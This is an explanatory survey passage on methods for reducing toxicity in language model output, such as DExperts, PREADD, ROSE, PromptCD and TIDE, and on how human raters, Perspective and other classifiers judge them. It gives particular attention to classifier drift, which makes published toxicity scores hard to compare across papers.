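Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, tested self-debiasing and PREADD on the same task. They selected 2,000 toxic messages from a politics forum on the website 4chan and had Llama 2 13B and two other models write replies. Llama 2's average Perspective score was 0.288 without intervention, 0.251 with self-debiasing and 0.208 with PREADD. However, they ran self-debiasing with $\lambda$ = 10, the mildest setting that Schick and colleagues reported, while their version of PREADD was equivalent to a strength of −1.5, which is stronger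 than the original. A higher $\lambda$ would probably have narrowed the gap but made the replies somewhat less fluent.

The paper's own method reached a score of 0.201 by penalising only tokens that the toxic prompt makes likelier and leaving the relative probabilities of all others unchanged. Increasing the weight of the penalty and adding a toxicity classifier lowered the score to 0.162.

### Subtracting a described character

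Contrast works just as well with a prompt that describes a speaker. Dekoninck and colleagues wrote the earlier methods as sums and differences of models, and used characters to illustrate this. A model prompted to write like a child produced a tidy fairy tale about a princess and a dragon. When they subtracted 0.6 times the same model prompted to write like an adult, the tale was about a unicorn that pooped ice cream. The subtraction seems to have removed some of the adult narrator that remained when they used the child prompt alone. This was only an illustration, and in their toxicity test they subtracted a model prompted for toxicity.

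Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to chatbots in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*. The ordinary system prompt describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant. ROSE also runs the model with a reversed prompt, which describes an "unhelpful, disrespectful, and dishonest assistant", and subtracts the resulting logits, multiplied by 0.5, from the ordinary ones. ROSE therefore acts against a described persona. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified the answers to dangerous questions as harmful or not. Safety scores increased by up to 14 percentage points on Alpaca, an early chatbot built on Llama.

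Zhong and colleagues also tested how much the description mattered by replacing the reversed prompt with one about a polka-dotted, pineapple-scented juggler and running Alpaca 7B on two multiple-choice safety tests.

| Prompt whose logits ROSE subtracts | CValues | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing subtracted | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| No system prompt | 71.4% | 55.1% |
| The juggler | 71.7% | 59.6% |
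| The reversed assistant | 72.5% | 60.7% |

On CValues, subtracting the juggler gave about four fifths of the improvement that came from subtracting the bad assistant. Subtracting almost any other prompt seems to strengthen the effect of the ordinary one, so the improvement on that test is weak evidence that the bad assistant in particular became less likely. On SafetyBench, subtracting the juggler didn't help, but subtracting the reversed assistant added only half a percentage point. Another of their analyses gives better evidence that the description matters. The more a prompt worsened the model's answers when used on its own, the more subtracting it tended to improve them.

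### Newer methods and their judges

The prompt-contrast line has continued with chatbots that have already had safety training. Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PromptCD*, pair a positive prompt, which encourages a chosen behaviour, with a negative prompt that discourages it or encourages its opposite. For each token, PromptCD computes

$$\log P^{\text{pos}} - \gamma \log P^{\text{neg}}$$

with $\gamma$ = 0.5, and it excludes any token whose probability under the positive prompt is too far below that of the likeliest one. The exclusion is essential. Without it, the share of Llama 2 7B's answers that contained a relevant answer in a question-answering test fell from 78% to 31%, because a token can score well merely by being very unlikely under the negative prompt.

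Bi and colleagues measured harmlessness on SafeEdit, a set of 1,350 adversarial requests covering nine kinds of unsafe content, including insults, illegal activity and breaches of privacy. They used a classifier trained to label a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe, a broader distinction than the toxicity Perspective measures. The share of safe responses rose from 41% to 97% for Llama 2 7B Chat, from 18% to 76% for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 10% to 39% for a version of Mistral 7B.

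It isn't clear how much of this came from the contrast, because PromptCD was compared with models that had no special prompt. In another test, which measured whether a model follows a text it receives, a good prompt alone raised Llama 2's score from 43% to 75%, and PromptCD raised it only one point further. The method acts against whatever its prompts describe. This could be a persona, but in these tests it was a behaviour.

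*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a different approach, TIDE, which directly targets the classifier's score. TIDE changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, and leaves the logits and weights unchanged. It is therefore not strictly a decoding-time method, but it serves the same purpose and also works while the model is in use.

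It starts by generating a continuation and sending it to Perspective. Next, it adds small random changes to the embeddings, generates a continuation for each changed version and scores those too. With $X$ for the embeddings, $\Phi(X)$ for the toxicity score of the resulting continuation, $U_i$ for the random changes and $\mu$ for their size, it estimates the direction in which toxicity rises:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

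Then it moves the embeddings slightly in the opposite direction and repeats the process until the score is below 0.5 or it has made ten attempts. One to three attempts were usually enough. $N$ was 8 or 16. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on 1,199 of RTP's challenging prompts, with three continuations for each. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3% for GPT-2 Large, from 61.7% to 6.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 29.5% to 0.3% for Qwen3 4B. These are the largest of the reported reductions, but Perspective scores both guided the search and measured the result. Because TIDE keeps searching until a continuation scores below 0.5, few of the final scores will be above that threshold.

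As a check, the researchers also scored the same continuations with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. The average maximum score was 0.11 for GPT-2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and they report that the two classifiers gave similar scores to the unmodified models. The drop therefore isn't due only to peculiarities of Perspective, although it might still depend on something toxicity classifiers share.

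The same study includes new results for older methods, and some show much smaller reductions than the original results. DExperts lowered GPT-2's average maximum score only from 0.591 to 0.527. SASA, a 2025 method that adjusts token probabilities using a learned boundary between toxic and non-toxic text, lowered it only to 0.579 at the highest strength in the main comparison. A likely cause is the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. Saglam and Kalogerias used 0.1, which makes a model pick its most probable token almost every time. In the worked example above, the base model's probabilities of 38% and 62% would become 0.7% and 99.3%. A correction then has little effect unless it changes which token is most probable. At a temperature of 1, with 25 continuations per prompt, SASA at the same strength lowered GPT-2's score from 0.912 to 0.448.

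Newer base models also produce less toxicity for these methods to remove. On BOLD, a set of more ordinary prompts, Qwen3 4B had an average maximum score of 0.03 with no intervention, so no method could have lowered it much. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore used only the challenging part of RTP, and their reductions apply to prompts especially likely to produce abusive text.

### From a lower score to a suppressed persona

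The methods differ in what they act against, and also in who or what judged the result.

| Method | What it moves the model away from | Type of target | Main judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | A model trained on toxic comments | Kind of text | Perspective |
| Self-debiasing | Text described as rude, threatening or obscene | Kind of text | Perspective |
| PREADD | Text described as offensive, or a toxic sentence | Kind of text | Perspective |
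| ROSE | A dishonest and disrespectful assistant | Persona | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| PromptCD | Behaviour described in a negative prompt | Behaviour | Safety classifier |
| TIDE | Continuations with high toxicity scores | The score | Perspective |

ROSE is the only one of the six that was tested against a described persona, and its results don't come from Perspective. The methods with Perspective scores act against a kind of text or the score itself. Anyone who cites those scores as evidence of persona suppression therefore needs an argument that connects the two. It has five premises:

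1. The toxicity score was lower with the method than without it.
2. Human readers would agree that the text became less toxic.
3. The two scores are on one scale, so the difference between them reflects the text.
4. The classifier doesn't miss any important harm.
5. If a model's text is less toxic, the model is less likely to speak or act as the unwanted persona.

The published results leave little doubt that toxicity scores fell, although the size of the drop varies with the prompts and the temperature. Readers may not agree with the classifiers, and Liu and colleagues and Pei and colleagues both asked people to rate some of the text. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same classifier and procedure, so Saglam and Kalogerias scored the older methods again instead of copying the published figures.

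If readers agree and the scale is the same, a lower score shows that the method made the text less toxic, which is useful whatever happened to the persona. If the classifier also misses no important harm, the text is safer overall. Only the final premise connects the text to the character behind it. There is good reason to doubt that premise, because banning 403 words lowered the score about as much as mild self-debiasing did, and a hostile character can still be hostile without those words.

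## Whether human readers and other judges see the same reduction

A lower Perspective score is useful only if people also find the text less toxic. In three studies that checked, readers also found that toxicity had fallen, but their judgments of which remaining texts were toxic matched the classifier's much less closely. Automatic judges can also give different results for how large a reduction is and which method reduced toxicity the most.

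### A large comparison of readers and Perspective

Welbl and colleagues ran the most detailed of the three human evaluations. They tested three ways of making their 1.4-billion-parameter model's output less toxic, both separately and in combination. The first was the data filter based on Perspective scores, which kept only 22% of the training documents at its strictest threshold, 0.05. The second was PPLM. The third was an output filter, for which the model generated up to four continuations. The filter returned the first one that a second classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.

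The methods worked very well when measured with Perspective. On non-toxic prompts, the output filter alone cut the toxicity probability from 44% to 5%, and all three methods together cut it to 1%. On toxic prompts, the filter cut it from 87% to 31%, and all three together cut it to 8%. Welbl and colleagues doubted that improvements at such low levels meant much, so they had people read the text.

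Human raters judged 300 samples from each of eight versions of the model. At least three raters, from a pool of 49, read each sample and marked the continuation as very toxic, toxic or not toxic, or said that they were unsure. The instructions came from Perspective's labelling scheme, except that raters saw the prompt and judged the continuation in that context, so they could recognise a harmless-looking phrase that completed an insult. They read the longer continuations, of up to 100 tokens.

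A random sample would have contained almost no high-scoring text from the heavily suppressed models. The researchers therefore aimed to take 30% of the samples from texts that scored at least 0.5 when the prompt was included, then weighted the ratings to correct the averages for this oversampling. They kept the share to 30% to protect the raters. Even so, more than 60% of the raters reported at least once that the task affected their well-being more than similar work without toxic text. This helps explain why human evaluations in this field are usually small.

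Average human ratings fell along with average Perspective scores, and versions that scored lower on one mostly scored lower on the other. The raters found the suppressed text about as grammatical and comprehensible as the original, so the models had not just started writing nonsense. However, the researchers had removed PPLM's most repetitive outputs before the raters saw the text.

Agreement among the raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.49 for the unmodified model and 0.48 across all versions, slightly higher than the 0.45 among the workers who labelled Wikipedia comments. The instructions left the raters unsure how to rate quoted insults, satire, neutral reports of war and rudeness towards Nazis. Their disagreement limits how closely any classifier could match an individual reader.

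### False alarms after strong suppression

Welbl and colleagues found a problem that the averages don't show. Most continuations from strongly suppressed models that scored above 0.75 on Perspective were false alarms, meaning that readers didn't consider them toxic. The share of false alarms grew as the interventions became stronger. The evidence for the highest score band is limited, since the version that combined all three methods supplied only three samples for it.

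A growing share of false alarms is what one would expect from a method that works. Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations before and after an intervention, with these invented results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 30 | 3 |
| Harmless but flagged | 10 | 10 |
| All flagged | 40 | 13 |
| Share of flagged texts that are toxic | 75% | 23% |

The number of toxic texts has fallen by 90%, but the number of flagged texts has fallen by only 68%, so the false alarms make the method look less effective than it is. They can also have the opposite effect. If the method had removed the 10 harmless texts and kept all 30 toxic ones, the number of flagged texts would have fallen by 25% with no benefit to readers.

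Many of the doubtful cases mentioned a minority group. Of the unmodified model's flagged continuations (those scoring above 0.5), 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. For the model trained with the strictest data filter, 30.2% of flagged continuations contained it. The share of flagged continuations containing "muslim" also rose, from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 of these continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% false alarms and 34% unclear.

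The 30.2% figure comes from a retrained model, so it doesn't directly describe decoding-time methods. But any method that removes insults and leaves neutral mentions of gay people alone would produce a similar shift. This becomes dangerous when a team keeps tuning its method to lower the score, because once most of the flagged texts are harmless, the easiest way to lower it further may be to stop the model from mentioning these groups at all.

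Welbl and colleagues also checked how well automatic scores ranked individual samples. The table shows the Spearman correlation between these scores and the human ratings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The output filter uses the second classifier.

| Version of the model | Perspective | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Data filter at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
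| Output filter | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Both filters | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Perspective's ranking agreed less with the readers' ranking after either filter, and least after both. It agreed slightly more after PPLM than before, so strong suppression doesn't always make the classifier less reliable. With about 300 samples per row, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

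The second classifier did better than Perspective in five of the six rows, even on text that it had filtered itself. This is surprising, because a filter should remove most of the toxic text its classifier can recognise. It may be because high-scoring text gets through the output filter only if all four attempts scored badly, which probably happens mostly with prompts that lead to abuse. Perspective was therefore not the best available stand-in for these readers, although it was the standard one.

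### Human ratings of DExperts and PREADD

Liu and colleagues asked people to compare DExperts with plain GPT-2 and three other methods. For each comparison, they drew two pairs of continuations for each of 120 non-toxic prompts, giving 240 pairs. Three crowd-workers read each pair and chose the less toxic continuation or called the two equal. In all four comparisons, the workers chose DExperts more often than the alternative. They rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 about 10 percentage points more often than they rated it more toxic, and found the two equally fluent.

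The 10-point lead is much smaller than the drop in toxicity probability from 52.0% to 12.8%, but the two results measure very different things. Toxicity probability covers 25 continuations per prompt, while the workers saw one continuation from each model at a time. Solving the worst-of-25 formula gives a flagged rate per continuation of at least $1-0.48^{1/25}$, or about 2.9%, for GPT-2 and $1-0.872^{1/25}$, or about 0.55%, for DExperts. The true rates are higher if toxic continuations cluster on a few prompts.

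At the minimum rates, the 240 pairs would on average divide as follows:

| Flagged continuations in the pair | Expected number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 232 |
| Only GPT-2's | 7 |
| Only DExperts' | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

Nearly all pairs would thus contain no text that Perspective flags as toxic. If the workers had responded only to flagged text and called every other pair equal, DExperts would have led by 2.3 points. It led by 10, so the workers' judgments don't contradict the classifier.

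Part of the gap may come from flagged rates above the minimum. The workers probably also noticed differences too mild to push a score above 0.5. In one published example, the prompt describes a woman who took sexy pictures with a man and "watched him". In GPT-2's continuation, he has sex with a pregnant woman in a bathroom. In DExperts' continuation, he plays drums on a rooftop patio. A reader can easily tell which text is less toxic, whether or not the classifier would flag either one.

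The lead is probably not due to chance. If the workers had preferred one continuation over the other in 40% of their judgements, the standard error of the lead would be between 2 and 4 points, depending on how often workers who read the same pair agreed. But the comparison is too small to confirm that DExperts made toxic continuations about five times rarer, because few of the pairs are likely to have contained a toxic continuation.

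The same arithmetic weakens a finding about dialect. Welbl and colleagues prompted their unmodified model with tweets in African-American English and in a dialect associated with white Americans. The toxicity probability was 72% for the first group and 59% for the second, but human raters gave the continuations almost equal average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. The researchers took this as a sign that automatic evaluation alone can mislead. But if all prompts in a group were equally likely to produce toxic text, the two probabilities would correspond to flagged rates of about 5.0% and 3.5% per continuation. With 100 samples per group and standard errors of 2 to 4 points, the human ratings were too imprecise to show a difference of 1.5 points.

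PREADD's human evaluation largely avoids this problem because Pei and colleagues used the 1,000 most toxic prompts, which lead to plenty of toxic text. Workers labelled 400 continuations from plain OPT-6.7B and 400 from PREADD with its fixed introduction. The share they judged toxic was 0.560 for plain OPT-6.7B and 0.438 for PREADD, a drop of 22%. The average Perspective score on the same set of prompts fell by 20%.

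This is the closest match between readers and Perspective in the three studies, but the closeness is partly luck. With 400 continuations per method, the human result is compatible with a drop of about 10% to 34%. The workers also judged plain OPT-6.7B more toxic than Perspective did. If Perspective's score were the probability that a reader finds a text toxic, its average for that model should have been near 0.56 instead of 0.375. The prompts may explain some of this gap, because the workers also rated relevance and so presumably saw them, and an abusive prompt can make the words that follow look worse. The workers still rated 44% of PREADD's continuations toxic.

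### Methods and judges with the same idea of toxicity

A fall in the score is weaker evidence if the method and the classifier learned what toxicity is from the same source. Most of the methods have some such connection to Perspective.

| Method | Where its standard of toxicity comes from | Connection to Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Human labels on comments that Jigsaw published | Same developer and similar labels |
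| Self-debiasing | Introductions based on Perspective's attributes | Same definitions |
| PREADD, fixed introduction | The researchers' own description | No direct one |
| PREADD, similar toxic sentence | Sentences with high toxicity scores in RTP | Perspective's scores |
| FUDGE, as Pei and colleagues tested it | Toxicity scores in RTP | Perspective's scores |
| Data filter | Scores of training documents | Perspective's scores |
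| Output filter | Human labels on Civil Comments | Comments that Jigsaw published |

Hartmann and colleagues describe a circular process in which Perspective supplies the labels, filters the training data and then scores the resulting models, so mistakes in its original labels go undetected in the evaluation. They count DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective's scores, but Liu and colleagues trained its helper models on labels from human annotators. The overlap between training and evaluation is therefore less direct than Hartmann and colleagues suggest, though it could still matter.

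Suppose the word "gay" is more common in toxic comments than in harmless ones because people often use it in insults. An anti-expert trained on the toxic comments gives the word a higher probability, so subtracting the anti-expert's logits makes the main model less likely to use it. A classifier trained on similar comments also associates the word with toxicity, so it gives the new text a lower toxicity score. Both make the same mistake, which looks like an improvement in a test that uses only the classifier. Liu and colleagues ran their human evaluation because they knew that classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities.

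It is hard to say how much the overlap helps a method. FUDGE's classifier learned directly from Perspective's scores, yet FUDGE did clearly worse than PREADD with its fixed introduction on the most toxic prompts and only slightly better on the random ones. Training on the judge's scores therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, and the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute FUDGE's small lead on random prompts to the overlap.

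The best reply to the charge of circularity is that human raters also found a reduction in toxicity. The raters in all three studies read the text itself and had not learned from word counts to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity. If the methods had only exploited the classifier's quirks, the human ratings should not have improved, so at least some of the reduction is real.

This reply is limited because Welbl and colleagues' raters followed instructions adapted from Perspective's. Their ratings can show where the classifier misapplies its definition of toxicity, but not whether the definition is a good one. The human evidence is also of little use for estimating how much the overlap inflates the reported reductions. The closest numerical match comes from the version of PREADD with no direct connection to Perspective. For DExperts, which has a closer connection, the 240 comparisons with GPT-2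 are too few to distinguish a fivefold reduction from, say, a threefold one.

### The best method can change with the judge

Another check is to score the same output with a different automatic judge. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, October 2026) did this for four activation-steering methods on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. All four methods move the model's activations from values typical of toxic comments towards those typical of harmless ones. Act fits this adjustment one layer at a time, and LinEAS fits all layers together. The researchers' own versions, IF-Act and IF-LinEAS, give more weight to the comments that seem to express toxicity most strongly. The comments again came from a Jigsaw dataset.

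One judge was a toxicity classifier that other researchers had built from the language model RoBERTa. The other was an LLM judge, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was asked whether a sentence contained toxic language and had to answer yes or no. The table gives the share of continuations that RoBERTa classified as toxic and the average probability that the LLM judge assigned to "yes".

| Method | Gemma, LLM judge | Gemma, RoBERTa | Llama, LLM judge | Llama, RoBERTa |
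|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.344 | 0.233 | 0.268 | 0.219 |
| Act | 0.083 | 0.044 | 0.257 | 0.100 |
| IF-Act | 0.031 | 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.073 |
| LinEAS | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.101 | 0.031 |
| IF-LinEAS | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.017 |

Every method lowered both scores on both models. On Llama, the two judges also ranked the methods in the same order. On Gemma, the LLM judge ranked IF-LinEAS first and RoBERTa ranked IF-Act first, so which method a team recommended would depend on the judge it used.

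The LLM judge and RoBERTa disagree about which method ranks first on Gemma, but the differences are small. The LLM judge scored 500 continuations, so its gap between the top two methods is six or seven texts. If RoBERTa also scored 500, its gap is four texts. Either gap could be due to chance. IF-Act also damaged Gemma's general ability more than IF-LinEAS did. It cut accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 55% to 44%, while IF-LinEAS cut it only to 52%. Most developers would therefore choose IF-LinEAS whichever judge they trusted.

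For plain Act on Llama, toxicity fell by 54% when measured with RoBERTa but by only 4% when measured with the LLM judge, so whether the method appears to work depends on the judge. When Dixon and colleagues used prompts from RTP instead, the two judges nearly agreed, with reductions of 47% and 42%. Agreement evidently depends on the prompts as well as the method, so a close match on RTP doesn't guarantee one elsewhere. The study included no human ratings that could settle which judge was right.

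Even classifiers with a common origin can disagree. In *UNIDETOX*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) compared several methods using both Jigsaw's Perspective and Detoxify, which was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, and each model generated 25 continuations per prompt. On Llama 2 7B, they tested a version of DExperts without an expert and LM-Steer, which adjusts the model's word embeddings during generation. The table gives the toxicity probability for statements about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion.

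| Method | Detoxify | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 58% | 42% |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 45% | 26% |
| LM-Steer | 47% | 19% |

Both methods clearly improved scores on both classifiers. DExperts was ahead by 2 points on Detoxify, but this was effectively a tie because scores typically varied by 3 points between runs. On Perspective, LM-Steer was ahead by 7 points, with a variation of only about 1 point. On another model, Falcon 7B, DExperts scored better on both classifiers.

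## When the classifier changes between two measurements

Two toxicity scores can be on different scales even if both come from Perspective. Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, and after an update the same sentence could get a different score, an effect called classifier drift. Inferring from a lower score that a method suppressed a persona means assuming that the scores with and without the method are on the same scale. This assumption is usually safe if one team scored all the text at about the same time, but it is often false if one score comes from an older paper.

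### Why Perspective kept changing

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain its classifier. Slurs and coded insults change over time, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that an early version rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. A newspaper that moderates comments wants such mistakes corrected at once, but a researcher comparing two methods needs the classifier to stay the same, mistakes included, so that any difference in scores comes from the text.

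Jigsaw offered only the latest version of its classifier and did not report which version had produced a score. It announced some changes in an online group but warned that unannounced updates might also change scores. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the largest changes they measured. The scoring date is therefore the best substitute for a version number, although two dates alone cannot show whether the model changed between them.

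### The same prompts in 2020 and 2023

Gehman and colleagues scored RTP before September 2020. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same text to Perspective again.

| | Published in 2020 | Scored again in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average score of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average score of the second halves of the sentences | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Whole sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
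| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

By these counts, the number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, although the paper reports 49%. About 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label and 232 gained it.

Many of the changes were clearly corrections. In 2020, Perspective scored "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" at 0.87, presumably because of the club's name, but in 2023 it scored the same text at 0.01. The score of "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and that of "Are you developing an IoT product" from 0.78 to 0.02.

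Some scores rose instead, especially for prompts with a swearword inside a longer word. The score for "They have made assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60. This fits Jigsaw's switch in 2022 to a model that handles unusual spellings better, but without version numbers it is hard to tell which update caused which change.

The later version therefore seems to be the better classifier, at least on these examples. But the gap between its scores and the old ones varies from text to text, so a researcher can't correct the old scores by adding or subtracting a fixed number.

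Perspective's scores for threats and severe toxicity shifted even more than its scores for toxicity. This matters for *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes* (2024), which uses severe toxicity to study behaviour on several platforms. The study reports that its Reddit scores date from August 2023 to February 2024 and its Wikipedia scores from before 2018. Readers need these dates to know that more than five years of retraining could explain part of any difference in toxicity between the two sites.

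### New rankings from old text

Drift also affected HELM. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of its 37 models in April 2023, when HELM had been public for less than six months. HELM had added the models at different times, and its older scores came from older versions of Perspective.

On toxic prompts, the toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking, where 1st is the least toxic. A model can move without a change in its own score if others overtake it. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B, for example, dropped two places although its toxic fraction stayed at 9.6%. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved the most, from 35th to 23rd place, as its toxic fraction fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

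A model could jump 12 places with only a small change in its toxic fraction, because the middle of the ranking was crowded. After the rescoring, the models from 17th to 32nd place all had toxic fractions between 8.3% and 9.6%. The least toxic models hardly moved in the ranking. Drift made HELM unreliable for choosing between two mid-ranked models, but it could still distinguish the best from the worst.

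### How drift can look like progress

The effect on research into suppression methods is more serious, because papers in this field often copy the scores of earlier methods instead of measuring them again. One example is *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization* (Yang, Yi and colleagues, 2022), which tested a method called UDDIA on GPT-2 Large. At every step of generation, UDDIA uses PPLM's toxicity classifier to temporarily adjust some of the model's bias terms, a small part of its parameters. If the resulting text is too unnatural, UDDIA discards it and starts again, adjusting fewer layers.

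Yang and colleagues tested their method, UDDIA, on the 10,000 prompts that Liu and colleagues had used for DExperts, and copied the scores of GPT-2 and four other methods from the DExperts paper. They reported an expected maximum toxicity (EMT) of 0.332 for UDDIA. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months after the UDDIA paper came out, its EMT was 0.236.

Imagine a team that develops a new method in 2023 and measures an EMT of 0.236. The method is exactly as good as UDDIA. If the team copies UDDIA's published score for comparison, the improvement seems to be

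$$\frac{0.332 - 0.236}{0.332} \approx 29\%$$

This gain comes entirely from changes in Perspective. Even a worse method could appear to be an improvement. A method with an EMT of 0.30 would seem to beat UDDIA by 10%, even though its EMT is 27% higher than UDDIA's when the same version of Perspective scores both.

Comparing scores from before and after a classifier change would have made Goodtriever look better than it was. Goodtriever steers a model with the same formula as DExperts, but replaces the two helper models with searches through stored toxic and harmless comments. *Goodtriever* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) reports an EMT of 0.22 for the GPT-2 Large version, which is 30% lower than the published 0.314 for DExperts. But when Pozzobon and colleagues ran DExperts again, they got 0.21, so the two methods were about equally good at reducing toxicity. Goodtriever's advantage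 was that it took 43% less time to generate text.

Goodtriever also rescored the existing output of four other methods. The next table compares the new scores with the published ones. All the published scores except UDDIA's come from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Published EMT | EMT in 2023 | Change in EMT | Published toxicity probability | Toxicity probability in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
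| GPT-2 Large, no intervention | 0.527 | 0.39 | −26% | 52.0% | 25% |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.38 | −27% | 51.8% | 24% |
| Further training on low-toxicity web text | 0.428 | 0.27 | −37% | 36.0% | 9% |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.24 | −34% | 21.7% | 6% |
| UDDIA | 0.332 | 0.236 | −29% | 17.2% | 4% |

The top row is the most worrying. A method that did nothing would have had an EMT of 0.39 in 2023. Compared with the published scores for GPT-2, it would have seemed to cut EMT by a quarter and toxicity probability by half. Its EMT would also have been lower than the published EMT for further training on low-toxicity text, a method that does reduce toxicity.

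Yang and colleagues' comparison may have had this problem too, because Jigsaw introduced a new kind of model between the DExperts paper and theirs. One version of UDDIA, designed to reduce both toxicity and social bias, had an EMT of 0.265, compared with the 0.314 they copied for DExperts. Classifier drift could explain some of that lead, but probably not all of it. UDDIA was still ahead, by 0.308 to 0.372, in a smaller test for which they needed new results for every method. That test used 175 prompts that mentioned men or women, each paired with a copy that swapped the gender.

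### Why drift does not cancel out

Drift did not lower all scores by the same proportion, so researchers cannot convert old scores to the new scale with a single multiplier. GPT-2's toxicity probability fell from 52% to 25%, a factor of 0.48. Multiplying other old scores by 0.48 gives about twice the measured values: 17% instead of 9% for further training on low-toxicity text, which originally scored 36%, and 8% instead of 4% for UDDIA.

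Toxicity probability is especially sensitive to classifier updates because it uses a 0.5 threshold. An update that lowers one continuation's score from 0.60 to 0.45 and another's from 0.95 to 0.80 subtracts 0.15 from both, but only the first stops counting as toxic. The update therefore lowers toxicity probability more for a model that writes many borderline texts than for one that writes blatant insults.

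False alarms probably add to this effect. Welbl and colleagues found that the share of flagged texts that were harmless grew with stronger suppression. If an update mainly corrects false alarms, as the football club example suggests, it should favour methods that have already removed most of the real insults. This could explain why the score fell more for further training than for plain GPT-2, although the Goodtriever team did not have people read the rescored text to check.

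Pozzobon and colleagues also compared the methods' positions on a scale from the least to the most toxic method. Measured by EMT, further training moved towards the harmless end after rescoring, UDDIA moved towards the toxic end, and the other methods barely moved. UDDIA may have moved because its published score already came from a later version of Perspective than the copied scores, so rescoring lowered it less. Its published EMT was 0.031 lower than GeDi's, but after rescoring the two were nearly equal.

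Scoring all outputs with the same classifier version makes methods comparable, but the size of a reduction still depends on which version is used. Further training lowered GPT-2's EMT by 19% on the 2021 scores and by 31% on the 2023 scores. Each figure reflects how one version of the classifier responds to the text, so neither is the true reduction.

The original evidence for DExperts holds up well. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-2 and the competing methods themselves, and in the 2023 results DExperts still had a lower EMT than every method in the table. Human ratings, which don't depend on Perspective's version, also show lower toxicity. Yang and colleagues report average ratings of 1.66 for GPT-2, 1.25 for DExperts and 1.20 for UDDIA on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most toxic. Drift gives little reason to doubt that these methods reduced toxicity, but it makes small differences between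 figures from separate papers almost meaningless.

### Old labels for prompts and new scores for continuations

Even a team that scores all its continuations on the same day can make the subtler mistake of mixing versions of Perspective. Most teams keep the prompt labels from 2020, so one version divides the prompts and another scores the continuations.

Relabelling prompts can raise the average rate of toxic continuations in both the toxic and non-toxic groups. For example, three toxic prompts might lead to toxic continuations 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and three non-toxic prompts 4%, 2% and 0% of the time. The group averages are 20% and 2%. If a new version of the classifier no longer rates the 10% prompt as toxic, that prompt moves to the non-toxic group and the averages rise to 25% and 4%, although the continuations and their scores are the same.

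The HELM results show this pattern. The table gives three toxic fractions for text-curie-001, all calculated from the same text.

| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores | 10.7% | 2.2% |
| New scores for continuations, old labels for prompts | 9.0% | 1.7% |
| New scores for both | 12.8% | 2.1% |

On toxic prompts, the model appears to have become less toxic under the old labels but more toxic under the new ones. Pozzobon and colleagues consider it incorrect to mix classifier versions and warn that doing so makes models look safer than they would under a single definition of toxicity.

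The old labels distort the results less when a study compares two methods on the same prompts and scores all the continuations together, because both methods are tested in the same way even if some prompts labeled toxic are only about arthropods. The results are misleading if a reader compares a paper that uses old labels with one that uses new labels, or treats a result as a model's absolute rate of toxicity on toxic prompts.

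### What researchers can do, and how many do it

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers release the generated text with its scores and the scoring date. Anyone who later proposes a new method should rescore the old text along with the new. If the old text is not available, its scores cannot safely be compared with new ones. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of control texts with every addition. If the control scores have changed, the maintainers should rescore all the earlier models.

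These recommendations depend on cooperation from other researchers. The team could rescore UDDIA only because Yang and colleagues helped, and the study covers only methods whose output was available. The team's data release, Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*, has separate folders for results from DExperts, UDDIA, HELM and RTP.

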